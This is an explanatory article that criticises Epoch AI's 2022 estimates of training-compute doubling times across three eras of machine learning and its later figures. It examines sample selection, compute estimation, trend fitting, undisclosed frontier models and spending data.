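# Criticisms of Epoch's Compute Trend Eras and Doubling-Time Estimates

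## What the 2022 analysis claimed and how its figures were produced

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. Researchers usually credit progress in artificial intelligence to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest of the three to quantify, so forecasters and policy researchers rely heavily on its growth rate. Many take that rate from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose estimates go back to a February 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. In it, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected training compute figures for 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952, divided the history of the field into three eras, and gave each a doubling time, the number of months it takes for the compute trend to double.

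The paper's six authors are Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group founded the institute after the success of the 2022 paper. All six authors are among the seven founders listed in Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*.

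Sevilla and his co-authors set out to measure how fast the compute demand of milestone models had grown. Published estimates differed widely. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked at 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A 2019 OpenAI addendum put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most compute-intensive system of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that was the most compute-intensive system of 2017. Estimates of recent growth thus ranged from more than elevenfold a year (a 3.4-month doubling time) to less than 1.5-fold (Lyzhov's doubling time of over two years). Sevilla and his co-authors had several times more data than Amodei and Hernandez, and they thought it could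 explain the disagreement.

### Training compute and FLOP

The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on non-whole numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second.) Under the conventions described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, integer operations stand in for floating point ones in some older systems, and low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones.

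Epoch AI estimates that the original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Its estimates are about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. GPT-4's training compute was therefore nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3's and more than six above the Transformer's.

In the 2022 paper, training compute covers only the final training run, the one that produced the published model. Developers usually train a system many times to settle on its design and settings, but the dataset excludes those earlier runs because researchers rarely report how much compute they used for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the institute's own summary of the paper. Even for the final run, the authors often had to infer the figure,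 either by counting the operations that the model's architecture requires or by multiplying the training time by the speed of the hardware.

### From a scatter of models to a doubling time

Each model supplies one point, with its publication date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on the vertical. The compute figures run from tens of thousands of operations to around 10²⁴, and on an ordinary scale the few largest models would flatten all the others against the axis. The authors therefore took the logarithm of compute and fitted a straight line to that, which is called a log-linear fit:

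log₁₀(compute) = a + s × (time in years)

The number a sets the height of the line. The slope s is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year, and the other ways of stating the growth rate follow from it:

- growth per year = 10ˢ
- doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / s, or about 3.61 / s

The paper's best-known result is a doubling time of 5.7 months, which means compute grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year. A year holds 12 / 5.7 = 2.1 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.1 is about 4.3. The equivalent slope is 3.61 (12 × log₁₀ 2) divided by 5.7, or about 0.63 orders of magnitude a year.

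Growth is better calculated from the doubling time than from the printed slope, which the authors rounded to 0.6. A slope of exactly 0.6 means a doubling time of 6.0 months and growth of 4.0 times a year. The small rounding difference compounds, so that over ten years the rounded slope gives a millionfold increase and the unrounded one gives a 2.2-millionfold increase.

The fitted line runs through the middle of the scatter, so it describes a typical model in the sample and can lie far below the largest model of its year. Multiplying every compute estimate by the same factor raises or lowers the line without changing its slope, so a threefold overestimate for all 123 models would not affect the doubling time. An error that grows or shrinks with the date of the model would change it.

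The 2022 analysis used a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. Each of 1,000 rounds drew a new random sample from the models in the dataset, in which some models could appear more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again. Each round also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates. The reported interval is the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. It accounts for chance in which models were in the sample and for modest, independent estimation errors, but not for a mistaken rule for choosing models.

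### The three trends

The main results fit in a small table. The last column converts the doubling times with the formula above.

| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 months | about 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 months | about 4.3× |
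| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 months | about 2.3× |

The 2022 analysis calls the first period the Pre Deep Learning Era. During this period, compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This trend is based on only 19 models over 58 years, about one every three years. Around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), growth sped up to a doubling every five to six months.

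The third era runs alongside the second instead of replacing it. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, some large companies trained models with far more compute than anything else published around the same time. Sevilla and colleagues put these "large-scale" models on a separate trend line and left the remaining "regular-scale" models on the old one, which continued at the same pace. The large-scale line starts much higher and climbs more slowly.

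The paper is inconsistent about how much higher the new trend is. The abstract gives 10 to 100 times more compute, while the conclusion has the new trend starting two to three orders of magnitude above the old one, which is 100 to 1,000 times. The doubling time for the first era also varies, from 21.3 months in the table to roughly 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. The last figure may come from the table's rounded slope of 0.2, which converts to 18 months. Readers who quote the paper should take the figures from the table.

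In the middle row of the summary table, which covers regular-scale models, the compute range doesn't match the doubling time of 5.7 months. The table lists the compute at the start and end of each trend, which allows a rough check. The first trend rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 58 years, which matches its doubling time of 21 months. The figures for the large-scale trend also agree. For regular-scale models, the listed range is 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over twelve years, which implies a doubling time of more than twelve months. In the paper's more detailed regression results, the same trend ends at 2 × 10²² FLOP, which does agree with 5.7 months. Part of the row in the summary table seems to come from a fit to a shorter period.

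This barely affects the doubling time, since the detailed results give 5.6 months for regular-scale models from 2010 and 5.7 from 2012. But the detailed results give an interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months for the fit from 2010, much narrower than the 4.3 to 9.0 in the summary table. Over ten years, the ends of the wide interval imply growth of 250 million times and 10,000 times, while the ends of the narrow one differ by a factor of about 18. Anyone who uses the paper's uncertainty in a forecast has to choose between the two intervals, and the narrow one seems to better match the fit that the table row describes.

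The choice also affects whether the two later trends appear to grow at different speeds. Only the wide interval for regular-scale models overlaps with the one for large-scale models. A fairer comparison uses the same years for both groups. For 2016 to 2022, the authors estimated doubling times of 5.9 months for regular-scale models (interval 4.4 to 7.9) and 10.7 months for large-scale models (interval 7.9 to 25.6). These intervals meet only at 7.9 months, which is decent evidence of a difference, provided one accepts how the authors sorted the models.

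"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" frames its eras "tentatively", and its authors write in the conclusion that they are "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". They first sorted the models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold to match. They add that the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise, and that the dataset is biased in important ways and probably contains mistakes. Epoch AI's summary of the paper lists the three eras among its "more speculative contributions". The authors state with fewer reservations their other main finding, that compute had been doubling about every six months, much more slowly than the 3.4-month doubling time that earlier forecasts had taken from OpenAI.

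That summary's figure of 10-billion-fold growth in training compute since 2010 is best avoided, because it is inconsistent with the doubling time of five to six months given alongside it. Doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years produces growth of about 40 million times, while growth of 10 billion times would need a doubling every 4.3 months. The larger figure presumably compares the modest models of 2010 with the largest models of 2022, and so includes the jump from one trend line to the other.

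### The later headline figures

Epoch AI has since expanded the dataset to more than 3,500 models and revised its estimate of the growth rate. In 2024, with three times as many compute estimates as before, it recommended describing recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year, or a doubling time of 5.2 to 6 months. The estimate most comparable to the 2022 result covers all notable models (the new name for milestone models) from 2010 to May 2024. It is 4.1 times a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, which is close to the 2022 figure of 4.3. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the first analysis already covered most of that period. For models released after February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4 times a year, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is too wide to show whether growth had slowed, sped up or stayed the same.

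The 2022 figure for the largest models held up less well. In its update, Epoch AI replaced its old method of selecting these models with a focus on frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their training compute had grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, while the old doubling time of 9.9 months implies growth of 2.3 times a year. The periods and definitions differ, but a forecaster who relied on the older figure would have greatly underestimated the compute used to train the largest models.

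Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives the newest and a slightly higher rate. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives this rate a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The new doubling time is close to the 5.7 months of 2022 partly by coincidence, because the older figure covers regular-scale models of all kinds since 2010 and excludes the largest ones, while the newer one covers only the largest language models of the 2020s.

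The rate may not describe the newest models well. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a 5 December post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later stages of training. Another user replied that the statement concerned most of the Claude models released in 2026, so a few may have used more. If this second-hand report is right, several leading models used at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The trend could still hold for the largest training runs, but it would be a poor guide to how much compute any particular leading model needed.

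All of these figures, from 2022 to 2026, come from the same four steps, and each step can introduce errors. The first is choosing the sample, since a list that favours famous or recent systems can have a different slope from the field as a whole. The second is estimating each system's compute, often from incomplete reports. The third is fitting the trend, and the result may depend on the year in which a line begins, which models count as outliers, and whether the analyst fits one line or two. The fourth is interpreting the result. Compute is an input, and developers also learn to get more out of each operation, so growth of 4.3 times a year in compute does not translate directly into any rate of growth in what the models can do.

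## Which systems are counted and how their compute is estimated

No trend can include every machine learning system, so Sevilla and colleagues set criteria for their 2022 analysis. A system had to have a learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or deployment in a notable setting. New systems are hard to judge this way because they have had little time to collect citations, so the researchers chose systems from 2020 onwards subjectively.

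Under the current tests in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or comparable historical significance. It also qualifies if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models they consider equally notable.

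The date of each change to the tests is hard to establish. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast of how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds, still listed 1,000 citations and a flat $1 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for either revision, and Epoch AI's main database page still gave 1,000 citations in mid-2026. Two analysts who downloaded the data a year apart may have worked with samples chosen under different rules.

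### How selection can tilt the trend

The cost test creates a problem that the 2022 criteria did not have. Training cost is roughly training compute multiplied by the price of an operation, so selecting models for their cost largely means selecting them for their compute, the quantity the trend is supposed to measure. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40% of that and rents for $2 an hour. A million dollars then buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more than that can enter the database even if it is obscure, while a model trained with a tenth as much needs citations, users or a benchmark record.

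The 1% rule sets a minimum cost that rises whenever someone trains a model more expensive than any before it. If the record is $500 million, the minimum is $5 million. In a sample chosen by this rule alone, every model would cost at least 1% of the record at the time, so the trend could not stray far from the growth of the record. The other tests weaken this effect by letting in cheaper models.

Epoch AI's handling of model families has a similar effect. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute. For a family with versions at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the entry is 10²⁴, ten times the family's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The rule doesn't affect papers with only one version, so if large families have become more common, it raises the recent end of the trend line more than the early end.

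Neither practice matters much to readers who only want to know about the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning point out that models near the frontier almost always meet one of the criteria. For 2023, when the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they expect the database to include most models of around 10²⁵ FLOP but far fewer of around 10²². Epoch AI itself says that, well below the frontier, the total number of published models could easily be four times higher than its projections. The problem is greater for trends fitted to all notable models, such as the one with a 5.7-month doubling time, because readers tend to take them as describing the whole field.

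Coverage is also uneven over time. On 13 June 2026, the full database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. Epoch AI took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search, so they are the systems that later authors remembered. The mix of subjects also changes, with language models making up 46% of the language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 and 77% of those since. In the 2022 analysis, the trend for language models ended at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, some 33 times higher than the trend for vision models, which ended at about 6 × 10²¹. On these rough figures, the shift towards language would by itself raise average compute about threefold. The field did move towards language, so this is not an error, but some of the measured growth comes from a change in the kind of model researchers build.

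Sevilla and colleagues addressed selection bias in an appendix on limitations, before others had given it much attention. They argue that a constant bias, like a uniform error in the compute estimates, changes the level of the trend line but not its slope.

This is correct, but only for biases that stay constant. If a sample leans more and more towards large models, and after twelve years overstates typical compute by a factor of 3, the growing bias adds 0.04 orders of magnitude a year to the measured slope. A measured doubling time of 5.7 months would then correspond to a true one of about 6.1 months, and measured growth of 4.3 times a year to true growth of 3.9 times.

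The subjective choice of models from 2020 on could have produced such a bias, since the authors concede that models people consider notable tend to be large and recent. Reporting delays could also have contributed, because Epoch AI adds the most prominent releases within days but can take several months to add lesser ones, so prominent models are temporarily overrepresented in the newest data. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their own fit for this reason.

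In the appendix, however, Sevilla and colleagues expected the opposite bias in recent years. They thought that adding more small models would shorten the doubling time, because the largest models had the slower trend. Their data for 2016 to 2022 give this some support, since the doubling time is 6.7 months with the large-scale models and 5.9 months without them. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the overrepresentation of large models grew over the period or was there from the start, which a list of notable models cannot show. The 2024 dataset, three times the size of the original, gave nearly the same growth rate. This is some evidence against a large effect, though a bigger sample chosen by similar rules would repeat much of the same bias.

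### Estimating one model's compute

Some developers report training compute outright. For the other models, Epoch AI has two main methods.

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations. Passing a piece of data forward through a neural network takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the connections, takes about twice as many. That makes about six operations per connection for each piece of data, which is then multiplied by the number of connections, the amount of data and the number of times the developer went through it. For the Transformer, Epoch AI counts 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token (a word or part of a word) in the forward pass, and triples this to include the backward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 25,000 × 300,000, or about 7 × 10¹⁸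 FLOP.

The other method starts from chip-time, the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI said that training had taken roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an Nvidia chip. The calculation is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI reported only the type of chip and the 2,500 days. The speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s is the V100's peak for 16-bit numbers, which Epoch AI assumed because a major company would probably have used that format in 2020. The 0.3 is utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is typically 30 to 50% for large training runs. At 50%, the estimate would be 1.4 × 10²². At 30% with 32-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is about an eighth as high, it would be about 10²¹. The guess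 about number format therefore affects this estimate more than the guess about utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, since that avoids both guesses.

### Random errors and drifting errors

The 2022 estimates had a stated error margin of a factor of two, based on how far the two methods had differed on a few papers. Epoch AI has used wider margins since June 2024, when it defined its confidence labels as 90% intervals: a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative".

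Epoch AI puts its GPT-4 estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its widest uncertainty band because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, the band runs from about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice GPT-3's compute, to 6 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4's. The band may overstate the uncertainty in compute for some models, since Epoch AI assigns it based on the least certain of three values: compute, parameter count and dataset size.

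Wide uncertainty bands on individual estimates have little effect on the main trend if the errors are independent. The 2022 fit for all models since 2010 covers 98 models over twelve years and gives a doubling time of 5.6 months. If each estimate were good only to within a factor of 10, the result would usually still fall between about 5.3 and 5.9 months, because the estimates that are too high and those that are too low mostly cancel out. Errors cancel less in a small sample, so for the 16 large-scale models, the same uncertainty could turn a doubling time of 9.9 months into anything from about 7 to 18.

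Errors that grow in one direction don't cancel out. Suppose compute grew 3.5 times a year for six years, and the estimates were accurate at the start but three times too high by the end. The overestimate grows by a factor of the sixth root of 3, or about 1.2, each year. Measured growth is then 3.5 × 1.2 = 4.2 times a year, which gives a doubling time of 5.8 months instead of the true 6.6. Adding more models with the same bias would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

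Such a drift is plausible because older estimates can draw on published architectures and training times, whereas many newer ones depend on guesses about how a company used its hardware. If those guesses tend to be too high or too low, measured growth will be too fast or too slow. Only the companies have the figures needed to check for such a bias.

### What the figure leaves out

The failed runs and experiments that the figure omits often use most of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI estimates in a note to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, with a similar pattern at other developers. As with selection, the omission does not affect the growth rate if final runs use a constant share of compute. But if that share halved over two years, growth of 5 times a year in compute for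 final runs would mean growth of about 7 times a year in all development compute.

Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, in a separate column. It relies largely on developers' own descriptions to decide what counts as fine-tuning, so two companies could do the same work, label it differently, and get different headline figures. If developers shift compute into later stages of training and call it fine-tuning, the headline trend will miss some of the growth.

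Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number precision, which instead raises its growth estimate. Training typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019. Chips can perform many more 16-bit operations in the same time, so switching to shorter numbers let developers buy more FLOP for the same money. Counting a 16-bit operation as half a 32-bit one, and spreading the switch over six years, would cut estimated growth from 4.3 times a year to about 3.8. I think Epoch AI's choice is defensible, since developers switched because shorter numbers worked nearly as well in training. But it means FLOP growth isn't a clean measure of growth in hardware or effort.

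### Models with no estimate

The trend can include only models that have a compute estimate. Our World in Data, a research and statistics site, charts the training compute of notable models. Bachler et al. (2026) explain in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most of the chart's points are indirect estimates by Epoch AI. One of Bachler's co-authors, Hannah Ritchie (2026), adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models, mainly frontier ones, are missing from the chart because researchers cannot estimate their compute. Nearly all the leading models of the past year lack an estimate, and no company has reported the compute of any model on her timeline of leading models.

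A trend line fitted to the remaining models has the right slope only if the missing models are similar, and there is little reason to expect that they are. Companies with the largest training runs may have the most reason to keep details from competitors, and a company that gets good results with modest compute may not want to reveal that.

Grok 4 shows how hard it has become to interpret the evidence on compute growth. xAI released the model in July 2025, and more than a year later Epoch AI still listed its training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the record. If the record had grown 5 times a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either growth in the largest runs slowed, or someone carried out a larger run without disclosing enough to estimate its compute.

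The same ambiguity came up in 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible reasons for the slower growth of their large-scale trend. People have also misread a flat record before. Lyzhov saw a stall shortly before GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. But the second-hand report about Anthropic's smaller training runs suggests that at least one leading company has not been trying to set a new compute record.

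### Spending and chips as substitutes

Spending and hardware are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch AI's explorer estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* tracks what two of them pay for it. For hardware in general, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives figures on chip sales, Epoch AI on the largest data centres, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) on the leading AI supercomputers.

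| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | about 5× |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 2023 to 2026 | about 4× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | to 2026 | about 3× |
| Record capacity of a single data centre | since August 2024 | about 3.3× |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | to 2025 | about 2.5× |
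| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5× |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and roughly half of its compute that year went to research and development. Half of those chips, running for 100 days at 40% of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times Grok 4's total. A shortage of chips therefore cannot explain why Grok 4 kept the record for the largest training run. But this estimate is an upper limit, and OpenAI may have used the chips for many smaller runs.

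The table also raises the question of whether the 5-fold rate can continue. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the computing power of the leading supercomputers only 2.5-fold, the remaining factor of 2 has to come from longer runs, higher utilisation, lower precision or the use of several sites at once. Runs cannot keep doubling in length for many years. Chip sales are a weaker sign of slower growth. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of capacity grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since, though the evidence of a further slowdown is not statistically significant.

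Global sales, however, are a loose guide to any one developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their share can rise, so their compute can grow faster than the world's.

Kumar and Manning combined two differing estimates to choose a growth rate for their forecast. Total training compute in Epoch AI's notable models grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023, while a projection based on chip production and developers' share of it gave a factor of 3.4 a year for all AI computing. They gave the hardware-based figure three times the weight and settled on 4.1, a choice they call subjective.

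Spending is also an imprecise measure of compute because prices vary by contract. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion in short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. Some of the growth in spending therefore bought less compute per dollar.

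Outsiders mostly don't know how much of a company's capacity goes into the final training run of a given model. For 2024, Kumar and Manning cite one estimate that 40% of AI compute went to training and another, from a model by Epoch AI, that 90% did. Because estimates for training as a whole differ this much, capacity data cannot fill in the missing points on the chart or yield a doubling time for training runs.

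Companies could close the gap themselves by publishing their compute figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Bachler and Ritchie want companies to disclose the training compute of each model, a more direct measure that Ritchie says companies already have to know for regulatory reporting. Kevin Lacker, commenting on her article, objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that operations on old and new chips are not equivalent. Common counting rules would address much of this objection, and even figures inconsistent by a factor of two would be far better than an estimate that may be off by a factor of 31.

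## Where the eras begin and how far outliers move the trend

An analyst with dates and compute estimates must still decide where one trend line ends and the next begins. Sevilla and colleagues put the first break at 2010, based on the history of deep learning rather than a fit to the data. The more common choice is 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips, beat its rivals by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition.

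Critics of the 2012 starting point argue that little about AlexNet was new. Researchers had trained networks of the same type on graphics chips by 2006. By 2010 they had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and had set records in recognising handwritten digits. The leading speech recognition labs adopted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, starts its fast trend in 2012 and describes using graphics chips as uncommon before then. Both accounts can be right, since a method may exist for years before many people use it.

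The date of the break between eras affects the level of the trend lines more than their slope. Starting the later line in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes its doubling time, and extending the first era to the end of 2011 shortens its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months. With a break at 2010, the early line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts at 10¹⁵. With a break at 2012, the early line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one starts at 10¹⁷, a jump of more than thirtyfold. Epoch saw no sudden jump in the data, so 2010 is the better place for a change of slope.

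Two trend lines that nearly meet can also approximate a smooth curve. Only 19 models date from before 2010, about three per decade, which is too few to distinguish a sharp break from a bend spread over ten years. OpenAI also aimed only for order-of-magnitude accuracy in its pre-2012 estimates. In 2024 Epoch AI mentioned smooth acceleration as a possibility and left it for later work. It did test hyperbolic growth, a curve in which the growth rate keeps rising, but only on models from 2010 onwards. That curve fitted notable models almost as well as a straight line did, and frontier models much worse. Frontier compute therefore probably didn't keep accelerating through the 2010s, but a gradual bend between, say, 2005 and 2012 would explain the data as well as a break in 2010. The choice matters for the claim that the field changed abruptly in 2010, but it hardly affects forecasts, which start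 from the recent slope.

### The large-scale models

The 2015 boundary divides models by size as well as by date. Sevilla and colleagues sorted the models intuitively, then fitted a rule to that sorting. Under the rule, a model counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. They also tried two lower thresholds on the 83 models from 2016 to 2022. For comparison, the fourth column below adds the share of models that would exceed each threshold if all of them came from a single bell curve.

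| Threshold | Large-scale models | Share of all 83 | Share expected from one bell curve | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 24% | 22% | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 31% | 27% | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 39% | 29% | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" calls the differences between thresholds small, which is fair for the doubling times. But every row assumes that there are two groups of models, so the check can't show whether two groups exist. At a threshold of 0.76, the share of large-scale models is about what a single group would produce. A separate class of giant models should also leave a gap beneath it, but lowering the threshold slightly brings in 12 more models. The surplus of large-scale models at 0.54 could come from two overlapping groups or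 from one lopsided group.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" acknowledges that 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, could reasonably be classed as either regular-scale or large-scale. It counts 16, 19 or 20 large-scale models, depending on the table. Splitting the models improves the fit of the trend lines: time explains 33% of the variation in compute among all models since 2016, but 48% among regular-scale models and 66% among large-scale ones. However, splitting any scattered points by height would have a similar effect, because it removes much of the vertical scatter within each group.

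Cost is the better argument for putting the large-scale models in a separate class. The paper cites rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and suggests that companies had begun to spend on a different scale for flagship projects. These figures suggest that AlphaGo Zero was exceptional even among the flagships. The authors admit that without inside knowledge they can't tell whether the models are a new category or the continuation of a trend. Rejecting the third era changes little, since the doubling time from 2010 to 2022 is 5.6 months with or without the large-scale models.

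### Three rivals with a single trend

Other analysts fitted one trend to the largest models and reached very different rates. OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time. It left out the Transformer, which it listed separately among important results that needed only modest compute. Its headline figure is a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, so the two end points alone give the published rate.

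Lyzhov's 2021 analysis began roughly where OpenAI's ended. He found that the record for training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. The stall looks even more complete in the 2022 dataset, where AlphaGo Zero ranks above GPT-3 and holds the record from October 2017 to August 2021.

In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) kept only the models in Epoch AI's data that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that bends towards slower growth around 2017 fitted these models far better than a straight line. Its Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, was 32 lower than the straight line's. By the convention Lohn used, a difference of 5 to 10 is strong evidence.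 However, AlphaGo Zero affects this result in two ways, because it is a high point on the chart and, under the 10% rule, it also set the minimum compute for inclusion for years afterwards. Lohn allowed that compute for all models might be growing more smoothly, and said that testing this would require a dataset representative of all models.

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to OpenAI mixing two trends. In their own data for almost the same period, the compute used to train 31 models doubled every 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample does not explain its estimate of 3.4 months.

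| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months | 8.7 months | 10.7 months |

In every row, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part. This is possible only because each part has its own line, and the second line starts far below the end of the first. For all models taken together, the first line rises from 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP and the second from 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP. Compute on these lines therefore rises by 5 orders of magnitude, drops by 1.3 between them, and rises by another 3.3. Without the drop, it would have risen by 8.3 orders of magnitude in 9.4 years, doubling every 4.1 months.

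The twentyfold drop in the trend line at December 2017 comes from a change in the sample, not from developers cutting their compute. The sample has about 6 models a year before that date and about 15 a year after it, and the additional models pulled the line down. The AlphaGo systems had also raised the end of the first line, but they don't explain the whole drop, because the regular-scale line also falls fivefold at the join. This weakens the paper's preferred explanation, since removing the large-scale models should have removed the drop. Chance may explain part of it, because the doubling-time intervals for all models in the two periods, 2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months, both include 5.7 months.

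A change in the sample can greatly alter a growth rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between states, gives the median training compute of notable models as 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, 3.0 × 10²⁴ in 2024 and 4.1 × 10²⁴ in 2025. The median grew 48-fold in the first year and 1.35-fold in the next. The paper attributes the jump to the arrival of large language models and uses only the 1.35-fold figure in its later comparisons. A forecaster would do better to use neither figure, because a median can jump when one kind of model replaces another in the sample, even if no developer has scaled up that fast.

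### Breaks in the larger dataset

Epoch AI compared possible shapes for the trend more formally in 2024, using 333 compute estimates from 2010 onwards. It tested a single straight line against a line with a change of slope, a line with a jump, and hyperbolic growth. For notable models, the straight line has the best BIC score, but this result is not reliable. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the change of slope won in 42% of the samples and the jump in 46%. A separate chi-squared test favours both at about the 1% level. The best date for the change of slope is December 2018, but the interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers most of the period. The data are insufficient to establish whether the trend for notable models has a break, or to date one.

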